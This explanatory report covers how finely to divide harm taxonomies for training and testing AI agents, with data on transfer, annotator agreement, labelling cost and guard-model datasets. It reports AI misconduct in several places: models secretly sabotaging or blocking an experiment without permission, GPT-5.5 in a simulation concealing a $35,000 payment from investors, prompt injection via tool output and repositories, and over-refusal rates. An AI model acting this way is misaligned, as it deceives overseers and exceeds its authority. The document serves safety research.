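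The test included five Claude models released after Anthropic had improved its safety training. None sabotaged the experiment in secret, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or changed it without permission and told the team. Honesty may have transferred better to the new situation than respect for the limits of the agent's authority. Without a comparison model that lacked the improved training, we can't tell how much of either result the training explains.

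### Exceptions behind a good average

Training can transfer well to most kinds of harm and still miss a serious one. Suppose it lowers the failure rate from 60% to 5% on 63 of 64 leaves but has no effect on the last. The average is then 5.9%, and a developer who looks only at that number will see almost nothing wrong. If the last leaf is rare but severe, such as emptying the company's account, it could matter more than all the others.

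Training can even make one kind of conduct worse, as Loye and colleagues found with instructions hidden in tool output. The calculation with t did not allow for such negative transfer.

Exceptions can also occur within what looks like a single category. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It sent 11 investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. When an investor questioned the figure, it left a $35,000 payment to the founder out of its reply, and it later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment. In another run of the scenario, it refused to send the notice at all. This is one transcript from a search for failures, so it doesn't show how common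 such behaviour is. But a developer who had tested only for forged minutes would have concluded that the model wouldn't help to conceal fraud.

So even if transfer makes narrow leaves unnecessary for training, a developer may still need them for testing. The developer may also need enough runs in each leaf to find a rare failure. In the experiment about the AI company, 10 of the 12 models never secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs each. For any one of those models, that result is compatible with a true sabotage rate as high as 16%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs in 5% of runs, a developer needs 59 runs.

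## Annotation studies: agreement and cost as labels become finer

To report an agent's failures by leaf category, a developer needs human or model annotators that can reliably assign each trajectory to the right leaf. Researchers usually check this reliability by measuring inter-annotator agreement. Agreement tends to fall as categories get narrower, but it also depends heavily on how clearly the categories are defined.

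### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that two labellers put in the same category. It can mislead when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two people check 100 of the office assistant's trajectories for payments without the required approval. Each marks 10, and five of those are marked by both. They also agree that 85 trajectories contain no such payment, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 10 trajectories at random would agree, on average, on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them.

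Kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If half the trajectories had contained such a payment, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

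The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be just as large in practice. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, a language model and human annotators agreed on 88% of decisions about whether an error code applied to a trajectory. Kappa was only 0.538, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement, p_e. Cohen's kappa (for two labellers) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) estimate it from how often the labellers chose each category. Randolph's kappa assumes all K categories are equally likely, so p_e = 1/K. With Randolph's version, 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.40 for two categories and 0.68 for 14. Raw agreement alone therefore makes a fine taxonomy look less reliable than it is.

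### How errors add up down a tree

Labelling errors compound down a tree, just as missed branches do. A labeller who picks the right child category 90% of the time at each level gets 73% of third-level labels right. Agreement between two such labellers falls faster, because both can make mistakes. With four children per category, they would agree on about 81% of trajectories at the first level and 54% at the third.

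When a third-level label is wrong, the first two levels are often still right, so a developer can collect fine labels and report coarser ones. The calculation also assumes that every level is equally hard to label and that mistakes are independent, but a confusing trajectory may be hard to label at any level, and some narrow distinctions are easy.

### Labels for whole trajectories in ATBench

*ATBench* lets researchers compare coarse and fine labels on the same trajectories. It contains 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, with an average of nine turns. Its generator produced safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario outline, and in some versions a risk planted early causes damage only several turns later.

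Each unsafe trajectory has one label from each of AgentDoG's three lists (risk source, failure mode and harm). If several labels fit, annotators choose the one most central to the chain of events. Five of the researchers checked all the benchmark's labels, with two reviewing each trajectory and a third settling disagreements. Separately, three graduate students who work on agent safety labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, and the researchers compared the students' labels with the final ones.

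| | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Students' agreement with the final labels | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| Labels changed in the full check | 64 | 67 | 34 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 12.5% | 7.1% | 10% |
| Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Accuracy of AgentDoG's guard model | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| Accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
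| Accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning | 32.2% | 12.3% | 31.5% |

All three students had their lowest agreement on failure mode, between 60% and 72%. Having more categories doesn't explain this, because Randolph's correction still gives a kappa of 0.65 for failure mode, against 0.82 for risk source and 0.83 for harm. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to close boundaries between categories. The failure-mode list is also the deepest of the three. It divides improper tool use into wrong parameters, malicious tools, tools that don't suit the context and unchecked outputs, while the harm list has only one level. The published figures don't show which categories the students confused, so it is unclear whether merging those four would improve agreement. Recounting the existing annotations with the four merged would answer this with almost no work.

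The full check changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only five of the 1,000 trajectories, but it changed 165 fine labels across 129 unsafe trajectories, about a quarter of the unsafe set. These changes probably understate how uncertain the fine labels are. Reviewers changed about 13% of the failure-mode labels, but the students, who labeled from scratch, disagreed with 33% of the final ones. A reviewer who sees an existing label only has to decide whether the trajectory supports it, and may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

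Models are also better at detecting a failure than at explaining it. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, reached an F1 score of 76.7% at telling safe from unsafe trajectories, while calling every trajectory unsafe would score 66%. Its accuracy on that task was 73.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy at identifying the failure mode was 13.5%, less than twice the rate for guessing. In one example, four models all recognised that a trajectory was unsafe, but none identified the failure, which was choosing a malicious tool. They picked broader categories such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". Doubtful labels explain only part of the low failure-mode accuracy, since the students matched those labels five times as often as GPT-5.4 did.

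Fine-tuning on 2,000 new trajectories from the same generator raised the failure-mode accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to only 12.3%. The model had started below chance, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the category names. On R-Judge, a benchmark built from real agent records, its accuracy at telling safe from unsafe rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. The fine labels may have contributed nothing to that improvement, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on safe and unsafe verdicts alone. The improvement is in judging trajectories and doesn't show that the model acts more safely.

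### Do more categories always lower agreement?

Rashid and colleagues had eleven researchers review the first two levels of their taxonomies. Three reviewers rated each item for accuracy, completeness, specificity and relevance, and they agreed at least 90% of the time. Rashid and colleagues report "significant disagreement" at the third level, which produced slightly harder test questions, but they give no figure.

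This fits the idea that narrow categories are less reliable, but it is weak evidence about labelling because the reviewers judged whether terms belonged in a taxonomy. People can disagree about the best three keywords for a topic and still agree on which scenarios fit each one. The 90% is also raw agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. Two reviewers who each approved 95% of the items at random would agree about 90% of the time.

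Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, varied the number of categories used to label chatbots' answers, for example as helpful, as an appropriate refusal or as a refusal of a harmless request. A classifier was 96.8% accurate with three categories, 94.2% with five and 89.1% with seven. Human annotators had a kappa of 0.87 with five and 0.72 with seven.

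The three-category version was the most accurate, but it merged helpful answers that respect the user's values with those that don't, and Fadli most needed to tell these apart. The seven-category version separated factual errors from conflicts with the user's values but brought no measurable benefit. Inconsistencies in the paper weaken its apparent case for stopping at five categories. It describes the three categories in two different ways, and the split it describes would turn five categories into six, not seven. The labels also apply to answers, and agreement could differ for scenarios or trajectories.

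Clear rules can make even a very fine taxonomy usable. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts AI agent failures reported on GitHub and in research papers into 65 types. A second annotator, trained on separate examples, labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers without seeing the original labels.

| Label | Categories | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
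| Who or what was responsible | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Ability involved | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Corrected for chance, agreement on the 65 types was about as good as agreement on the five stages. The two annotators' raw agreement, estimated from kappa and how common each category was on GitHub, was roughly 85% for the three responsibility categories and 70% for the 65 types. The finer labels therefore doubled the share of failures with a disputed label, from roughly 15% to 30%. The sample averaged only two or three GitHub failures per type, so it hardly tested agreement on the rare ones.

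Finer labelling can also mean judging smaller pieces of a text with the same categories. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness, measured by Randolph's kappa, rose from 0.74 with whole answers to 0.90 with single sentences. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, and agreement on whether the answer warned of risks was low either way.

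The researchers suggest that a physician can check a fact within one sentence but needs the whole answer to judge relevance. The same may be true of agents. A labeller can tell from a single tool call that the assistant typed the wrong account number, but has to read the earlier messages to know whether anyone approved the payment. Labelling each step separately could therefore raise agreement about whether the assistant made an error like this but lower agreement about whether it had approval.

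### Overlapping definitions and hard cases

Labellers sometimes agree about what happened in a trajectory but choose different leaves because the definitions overlap. Other disagreements are about what happened. For example, the manager might reply "Fine, go ahead" to an email thread that contains both the caterer's £900 quote and the £960 bill, and the assistant might then pay £960. Labellers may all know what "amount changed after approval" means and still disagree about whether the manager approved the higher amount. Merging leaves wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether the assistant did anything wrong.

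Better definitions help annotators agree when labels overlap. In a pilot by Li, Bahsoon and Chen, kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between labels were unclear. They then wrote rules for these boundaries, such as labelling a fault by the stage where it first entered rather than where it became visible. Agreement was much higher in later figures, although practice probably helped too. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail, two annotators agreed on 71.4% of one set of 21 cases before discussing their definitions. Afterwards, agreement on that kind of label was 88.2%, though 21 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

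One unclear category boundary can cause much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labeled 536 failures in multi-agent systems. Kappa was 0.811 for one type of label, but only 0.374 for a category that depended on deciding when an agent was repeating itself or had stopped making progress. That category also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels added in the final version, so the researchers gave it an explicit rule.

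Annotators can disagree often even when they have few categories to choose from. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators decided whether each step of a long agent run contained an error. They had trained on other runs and had to give evidence for each error, but their agreement (kappa) was only 0.538. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators looking for the origin of a failure named the same responsible role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart, and a clearer boundary between neighbouring steps wouldn't fix disagreements that large.

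A developer can often tell the two problems apart by counting which leaf categories labellers confuse. A rule or a merger should help if most disagreements are between two neighbours, but probably won't if they are spread over the whole tree. In *TraceML* (2026), a person checking 100 labels describing the purpose of code changes agreed with 81% of them when there were six classes. Merging the six classes into three raised agreement only to 83%, so most of the disagreements were between classes that stayed separate.

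*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates the repair. Four language models label the same trajectories, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the system proposes merging, adding or relabelling categories and tries again. Models may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't show that people would agree. Models can also disagree with each other. When two models labelled failures in six tasks for *BenchTrace* (2026), a test of how well agents reflect on their mistakes, kappas ranged from 0.230 to 0.641. The researchers attribute low values on two of the tasks to more complex lists of failures.

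High agreement can't be the only aim, since annotators would always agree if a taxonomy had only one category. The caterer's thread may also be a valuable training scenario because people disagree about it. Before using it, the developer should decide what the assistant should do, which is probably to ask the manager.

### What finer labels cost

The table estimates the cost of labelling 1,000 of the office assistant's trajectories when "financial harm" is divided once, into four leaves, and three times, into 64. If the trajectories are as long as those in *ATBench*, each has about 3,950 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and takes 12 minutes to read. The estimate adds a minute for each level of the tree, which is in line with Bologna and colleagues, whose physicians took about four minutes to read a short answer and rate it in three ways. Those physicians earned $25 an hour, and the table uses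 the same rate.

Two people label each trajectory, and a third settles disagreements. The table assumes 90% accuracy at each level, as in the earlier calculation.

| | One division | Three divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per reading | 13 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Two readings of each trajectory | $10,800 | $12,500 |
| Trajectories that need a third reading | about 190 | about 460 |
| Cost of third readings | $1,000 | $2,900 |
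| Total for 1,000 trajectories | $11,800 | $15,400 |
| Total for 100 trajectories per leaf | $4,700 | $98,500 |

Labelling the same 1,000 trajectories at three levels costs only about 30% more, because reading takes most of the time. Fine leaves become expensive when the developer needs 100 trajectories to measure each leaf (last row), which requires 400 trajectories with four leaves and 6,400 with 64. These figures exclude the cost of generating the trajectories and of writing and testing the definitions.

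The labeller has to read the trajectory anyway, so asking for a fine label adds little work as long as the labeller can give a broader one instead. Li, Bahsoon and Chen had annotators choose the most specific type that the evidence supported, with general codes for cases where only the broad category was clear. In the office assistant's case, a labeller who can see that a payment lacked approval, but not why, could give the broad label instead of guessing the reason.

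Labelling smaller pieces of an answer takes longer and costs more. The physicians took 460 seconds to rate six sentences of an answer, at about $3.20, compared with 239 seconds to rate the whole answer, at about $1.70. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences gave similar results for about the cost of rating the whole answer. Rating only a sample of steps is riskier for agents, because the sample could miss the step that transfers money.

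Language models can reduce the work by drafting labels for people to review. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps. The researchers considered these too expensive to label by hand alone, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people independently reviewed and finalised them, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Some of that agreement may come from both people starting with the same draft. To measure this, a developer could have two people label 100 trajectories without seeing a draft, which would cost $1,250 at 15 minutes each.

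## How builders of safety datasets have set depth

Builders of safety datasets differ widely in how finely they divide harm. *Beyond Task Completion* uses five hazard families. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard model, describes a taxonomy with 2,940 subcategories. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead merged the categories of nine earlier datasets to build one called GuardZoo.

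| Dataset | Levels | Leaves | Examples | Examples per leaf | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Task Completion* | 1 | 5 | 460 | 92 | Training agents that operate a computer |
| STAR-1 (Wang, Tu and colleagues) | 1 | 8 | 1,000 | 125 | Training chatbots |
| GuardZoo (Mo and colleagues) | 1 | 15 | 32,460 | 2,164 | Training and testing guard models |
| *AgentDoG* | 1 or 2 in each of three lists | 8, 14 and 10 | Over 100,000 | Over 7,100 | Training a guard model |
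| *AgentDoG 1.5* | 1 or 2 in each of three lists | 15, 21 and 11 | About 1,000 | About 48 | Training a guard model |
| AgentAlign (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | 64 | 14,739 | 230 | Training agents |
| DriveSafe (Kumar and colleagues) | 4 | 129 | 129 | 1 | Testing in-car assistants |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 3 | 2,940 | 1,259,451 | 428 | Training and testing a guard model |

The figures per leaf are simple averages that include any harmless examples. For the two AgentDoG datasets, the averages use the longest of the three lists. The AgentAlign row leaves out 4,010 examples from two public collections of tool-use data.

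Datasets with more examples tend to have more leaves, but the two are only loosely related. HaloGuard has 85 times as many examples as AgentAlign and 46 times as many leaves. Under the square-root rule from the simple model of bias and variance, 85 times as many examples would justify only about nine times as many leaves. This doesn't show that either project chose badly, because they cover different harms and train different kinds of model, but neither seems to have used such a rule.

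A finished dataset shows that it is possible to fill a taxonomy of that size. Its builders usually explain in the accompanying paper why they chose that size, and sometimes indicate the cost. But they normally make only one version, so their results can't show what the depth contributed. If the trained model does well, the cause could be the number of examples, the filtering, the base model or the training method.

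### Sixty-four harms and one response

Zhang and colleagues took their categories from an earlier taxonomy for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and kept those that involve taking action. This gave them eight top-level categories, each with seven to nine subcategories.

The researchers generated examples at a finer level than the 64 leaves. They used 240 sequences of actions, nearly four per leaf, and generated an average of 61 examples for each sequence. In one sequence, the agent searches for valuable content, saves and alters it, and publishes it under another name. In effect, the researchers divided kinds of harm at two levels and then divided again by method. A developer could do the same with "paying a fraudster" by listing the ways a fraudster might reach the office assistant, such as a forged invoice or a message about a new bank account.

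The trained models became much safer on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks in 11 categories and a harmless counterpart for each task.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | After | Harmless tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

When Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen without the harmful examples, it lost most of its gain in safety. When they left out the harmless examples instead, its score on harmless tasks fell from 64% to about 35%. They didn't try merging the 64 subcategories into the original eight categories, so the results don't show whether the second level helped.

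It probably mattered less here than it would for the office assistant, because every harmful example ends in a refusal. The tree's eight kinds of bias, for example, make the requests more varied without giving the model a new decision to make. The models also improved on AgentHarm's harassment and hate speech tasks. The tree doesn't list either category by name, but it does list cyberstalking and ethnic stereotyping, so the improvement is only weak evidence of transfer.

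### Adding leaves for new kinds of agent

*AgentDoG* kept the categories in each list roughly balanced but deliberately left some rare combinations rare. It had enough trajectories, over 100,000, to cross three lists. That averages about 89 for each of the 1,120 combinations, or 46 if the total includes trajectories that later failed the quality checks.

The extra leaves in *AgentDoG 1.5* cover two more kinds of agent. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that remembers things between sessions and can use plugins, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* adds five leaves for OpenClaw and two for Codex to the original eight for sources of risk. One OpenClaw leaf covers uncertainty about who sent an instruction, and one Codex leaf covers malicious instructions hidden in a code repository. The paper also adds one leaf to the list of harms, for legal and audit problems.

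The developers add a leaf when a new setting creates a risk that no existing category describes precisely. They expect this mainly when an agent gains a new kind of memory, permission, file, way of running code or channel for messages. If an existing category still fits, they write a note on what it means in the new setting. For example, "Failure to validate tool outputs" remains one category, but for a coding agent it includes trusting a misleading test result. Such notes can guide the generating model towards new scenarios without spreading the examples over more leaves.

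Adding leaves this way can create overlap. If an office assistant pays the caterer £960 when only £900 was approved, the payment fits the old category "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". It also fits two new ones, "approval bypass or missing human-in-the-loop" and "action scope overreach". Two of the new sources of risk are compromised supply chains, one for OpenClaw's plugins and the other for the software packages that Codex installs. Separate leaves make sense when each agent has its own benchmark, but in a combined training set the two leaves are very similar.

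The guard model needed surprisingly few examples. After balancing a larger pool by category, the developers kept only about 1,000, which they chose as follows:

1. They collected a small set of prompts asking for a safety judgement, and paired each with a correct judgement and one that misses the risk.
2. They calculated the change in the model's parameters that would make the correct judgements more likely relative to the wrong ones.
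3. They scored each training example by how far training on it would push the parameters in that direction, and kept the highest-scoring examples.

The score does not account for the taxonomy, so a rare type of failure could lose most of its examples at this stage. The average of 48 examples per type is therefore a poor guide to how many any particular type received.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter guard model identified the type of failure in 27.5% of ATBench's unsafe trajectories, compared with 16.5% for its predecessor of the same size. Accuracy on sources of risk rose from 46.8% to 75.2%. But the developers had also changed the base model, added written reasoning to the training data and introduced reinforcement learning, so the new leaves may not have contributed to the improvement.

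In a more direct test of fine labels, the developers trained one model both to give a safe or unsafe verdict and to diagnose the failure. Its verdicts on ATBench were right 78.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on verdicts alone. The developers suggest that learning to diagnose a failure gives the model a useful intermediate step. However, the model named the right type of failure only 9.5% of the time, not much better than guessing, so good diagnoses are unlikely to explain its better verdicts. On R-Judge, it was slightly less accurate than the verdict-only model, at 90.4% against 92.2%. Finer labels also brought a gain in AEGIS2.0, but it was small and disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues added refusals to the training data.

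### Merging nine datasets into one

Mo and colleagues started from datasets that used different names for similar harms. Some datasets had only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They first combined categories that meant nearly the same thing, such as "violence and physical harm" in one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. This left 19 categories. They then reduced the list to 15 by merging categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

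It makes sense to merge two categories that name the same harm, but the fact that two categories often appear together is a weaker reason, especially if they will later be used to generate scenarios. Most payments to fraudsters also lack a valid approval, so "paying a fraudster" and "paying without the required approval" would often appear together in the office assistant's records. If the developer merged them, the generating model would probably write mostly about fraudsters, and cases like the caterer's £960 bill would become rare again. Mo and colleagues didn't face this problem because their conversations already existed.

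Merging categories didn't remove the overlap between them. About 35% of GuardZoo's unsafe examples belong to more than one of its 15 categories. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because one conversation can involve several harms, and GuardZoo allows several labels for each example.

Labelling with even 15 categories required a lot of human work. Three language models from different companies labelled all 32,460 conversations, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three gave the same verdict and categories. Their labels differed on 12,327 conversations (38%), which human annotators then had to settle.

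Mo and colleagues then grouped the 15 categories into five domains for a guard system called RouteGuard. Each domain has a small specialist model, and a router selects which specialists check a conversation. On the agent-safety categories, the specialist had an average F1 score of 94.4, against 80.6 for a single model of the same size that covered every domain. On non-violent misconduct, the specialist scored slightly lower than the single model, at 81.5 against 82.6. Across all categories, the full system averaged 71.0 with the largest router, against 70.5 for the best single model. Broad groups can therefore be useful for dividing work between models even when the labels are narrower, but the overall benefit here was small.

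Performance on the narrower labels also dropped sharply on new data. On conversations from two datasets held out of training, the F1 score for detecting unsafe content fell from 91.5 to 66.3, while the average score across categories fell from 71.0 to 30.4. Some categories may be rare in the new data, which would make their scores unreliable. Still, a guard model that accurately sorts data from familiar sources into leaves may fail to do so with unfamiliar trajectories.

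### The case for 2,940 subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* makes the most detailed argument for very fine division. Its guard model reads a user's prompt and decides whether to let it through. The developers wrote 46 policy files, which they call constitutions, and divided them into 490 categories and those into 2,940 subcategories. They generated 1,259,451 records from this tree, trained the model on 1,227,290 of them, and held back the rest for evaluation and testing.

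Many of the 2,940 subcategories describe harmless subjects. Of the 46 files, 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and education and contain 524 subcategories. The 29 files about harms also list harmless subjects that a guard might mistake for harmful ones. A pilot file on violence has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones. If the 29 files had the same proportions, the tree would contain about 1,280 harmful subcategories.

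The average of 428 records per subcategory also covers far fewer than 428 different situations. Most of the records are translations into 46 other languages, and only about 160 per subcategory are in English. Some of the English records repeat a prompt in another form, such as a role-play or encoded text, which helps a guard recognise disguised requests.

The developers give several reasons for the fine division:

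- **Variety.** Narrow subcategories force the generating model to cover more of each harm.
- **Harmless twins.** A narrow harm has obvious harmless neighbours. For choosing materials to start a fire, these include fire-investigation reports and campfire skills. Both sides contain words such as "accelerant", so the guard has to learn about intent instead of vocabulary.
- **Different treatment of different harms.** The developers allow little harmless material close to chemical weapons, for example, and much more close to fraud.
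- **Traceable failures.** When the guard makes a mistake, a developer can see which subcategory it came from, and a customer can match subcategories to its own rules.

The harmless twins help prevent over-refusal, but each one requires a narrow example, not a narrow category. HaloGuard's generating model writes each harmful prompt together with its twin, and a developer could ask a model to do the same within a broad category. Wang, Tu and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones in a dataset with only eight categories. A fine-grained taxonomy mainly helps the developer check that no important twin is missing. Treating harms differently doesn't require 2,940 subcategories either, because HaloGuard's developers set the risk level for each policy file.

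The report also names three risks of fine taxonomies: too few examples in some subcategories, inconsistent boundaries and noisy labels. To address the first, the developers set a target for each subcategory and sample more heavily from those that fall short. This evens out the counts but adds no new situations, so a subcategory with few examples still needs new prompts. To keep boundaries consistent, they rely on the lists of harmless neighbours and the risk levels, which help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones but don't help separate one harmful subcategory from another.

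To handle noisy labels, they reduce the final label to safe or unsafe and have another model check each record. This is probably the most effective of the three remedies, because it doesn't require choosing reliably between thousands of labels.

The smaller version of the guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven benchmarks. The best competing model, which is almost nine times as large, scored 87.0. The developers didn't train a version on a coarser taxonomy, so we can't tell from these scores what the 2,940 subcategories contributed. The developers also used over a million records, matched harmless examples and several rounds of checking, any of which could explain the lead.

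Familiar writing styles may also explain part of the result. To make the synthetic prompts realistic, the developers imitated existing ones, including training data associated with four of the seven benchmarks. The larger version had its two biggest leads on two of those four, ToxicChat and WildGuard. But it did worse than several competitors on Aegis, another of the four, so familiarity can't fully explain the result.

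Since a company wrote the report about its own model, independent tests would be valuable. The developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors against their own constitution and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 51% of them. The report also gives inconsistent error rates for the larger version, which wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless prompts and misses 7.7% of harmful ones in one table, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another.

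A very fine taxonomy can still leave a large gap that affects all its subjects. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller guard wrongly flagged 22% of harmless English prompts, but 69% of those in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute the difference to limited safety data in those languages, which dividing harms further would not have fixed.

The guard also checks only the user's prompt. It would check the harmless request "Please pay this month's invoices", but not the caterer's £960 bill in the mailbox. The developers say they did not design it to inspect tool calls or secure an agent from end to end. Their experience shows that a team can generate prompts from thousands of subcategories, but agent scenarios take more work to produce.

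### Generating finely and labelling coarsely

HaloGuard's developers use different levels of their taxonomy for different jobs. They generate data from 2,940 subcategories, train the model to answer with one of 75 labels, and reduce that answer to safe or unsafe when the model runs. HaloGuard has five to eight times as many labels as earlier open guard models, which have 9 to 14. The developers describe their taxonomy as over a hundred times finer, but they are comparing their subcategories with the other models' labels.

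The next table shows how many records the 21,710 in its evaluation set would provide at each level if they were spread evenly.

| Level | Number | Evaluation records for each |
|---|---|---|
| Policy files | 46 | 472 |
| Categories | 490 | 44 |
| Subcategories | 2,940 | 7 |
| Output labels | 75 | 289 |
| Verdicts | 2 | 10,855 |

Seven records per subcategory are too few to measure failure rates, which weakens the claim that failures are traceable. If the guard mishandled 10% of the prompts in a subcategory, it would have a 48% chance of getting all seven right. With 44 records, the chance of no failures would be about 1%. A failed prompt's subcategory can still suggest where the problem is, and the developers can check by generating more prompts in that subcategory.

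Fine labels take almost no extra work when they come from the generating prompt, because the builder already knows which leaf of the taxonomy each scenario came from. To catch mislabeled prompts, HaloGuard's developers have a judge model compare each record with its specification and rewrite any that don't match.

Zhang and colleagues also generate scenarios from fine risk categories, but their models learn only whether to refuse a request or carry it out. The *AgentDoG* developers keep the fine labels so that the guard can explain what went wrong.

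For the office assistant, a developer could generate scenarios from the leaf category "amount changed after approval" and store that name with each scenario, but train a guard model to report only the broader category "payment without the required approval". If two leaf categories later proved indistinguishable, the developer could merge them in the records without relabelling anything or changing what the guard reports.

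## Choosing where to stop dividing

Taxonomy builders already use several stopping rules. Most guard against only one problem, and nobody seems to have compared the rules by training agents on the resulting scenarios.

### Stopping rules in use

The simplest rule is to set one depth for the whole tree. Kumar and colleagues used four levels, Wang, Chen and colleagues set a maximum of three or four, and Davidson and colleagues let the user choose. A fixed depth limits the tree's growth and makes its size predictable, but it treats every branch alike, so a branch with two distinct problems fills up with near-duplicates and one with thirty stops too early. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can always reduce the depth of a tree that turns out too fine. That is a reason to set the limit slightly too deep, provided someone prunes the tree afterward.

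Some methods let a branch end early. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language models divide nine kinds of unsupported claim that can appear in reviews of scientific papers. A branch ended at a maximum depth or when the model proposed no valid subcategories. A model can nearly always propose another subcategory, so this rule needs other checks. Lin and colleagues kept only categories that several models agreed on. A panel of models then narrowed 86,800 pairs of categories to 434 that overlapped heavily, and experts decided which to merge. The final taxonomy has 265 categories across all levels.

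*ReLTEx* (Ghamlouch and Alam, 2026) uses a classifier to score how plausibly each proposed child category belongs under its parent. A branch stops growing if too few children pass a threshold, or if their average score falls too far below the average one level up, so each branch gets its own depth. But the paper's main benchmark expanded only the original categories, so it did not test the stopping rule. A category can also clearly belong under its parent and still be useless for training, such as "bills from caterers" under "bills".

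A cap on the number of children per node, such as TreeSynth's limit of ten, prevents division along a dimension with endless values. But some categories do have many kinds. *Opir* (2026) presents a safety classifier with 854 leaf labels on three levels. Its category for violence and physical harm has five subcategories, while the one for biological, medical and environmental harm has 22. A cap of ten would have forced the developers to merge some of the 22 or add another level.

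Requiring a minimum number of examples per leaf protects against sparsity. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups a standard list of 12 hazards into seven categories so that each keeps enough training examples. The rule works badly for severe harms that are too rare to meet the minimum. *PROBE* (2026), a study of software bugs, uses a language model to merge small categories into their closest neighbours, but keeps any that is a distinct kind of mistake no other category covers. It also merges near-duplicates of any size.

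Another option is to look for more examples before giving up on a category. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system that sorts a collection of texts into categories, then tests the categories on texts it has not yet read. If fewer than five of these fit a category, the system searches for texts that resemble the category's description, and it cannot finish until every category has five. A developer who generates scenarios can write more instead of searching for them. A leaf in generated data is small mostly because the developer generated few scenarios for it, so its size alone is a poor reason to merge it.

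Merging categories that often occur together, as Mo and colleagues did, removes duplicate names for one harm but can also combine two different harms. Checking the overlap in both directions helps distinguish these cases. If 90% of payments to fraudsters lack a valid approval, but only 20% of payments without a valid approval go to fraudsters, the two categories should stay separate.

*TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) measures overlap from the text of the categories. Its exclusivity score is 100 × (1 − s), where s is the average embedding similarity across all pairs of leaves. The system regroups the material into fewer categories if the score is too low, and into more if the leaves are too vague or miss too much of the material. However, an average can hide overlap between particular leaves. A tree with 64 leaves has 2,016 pairs, so one pair of exact duplicates lowers the score by less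 than 0.05 points.

Stopping when experts disagree helps avoid boundaries that nobody can apply, but better definitions can often reduce the disagreement. In *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of factors that influence how organisations respond to cyberattacks, rewriting the definitions raised kappa from 0.39 to 0.527. Having more categories need not lower agreement either. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, the same panel of models labelled agent failures using a generated list of 29 types and a hand-made list of 20. When the labels were grouped into three broad areas, those from the generated list matched the experts' labels better, with a kappa of 0.68 against 0.52.

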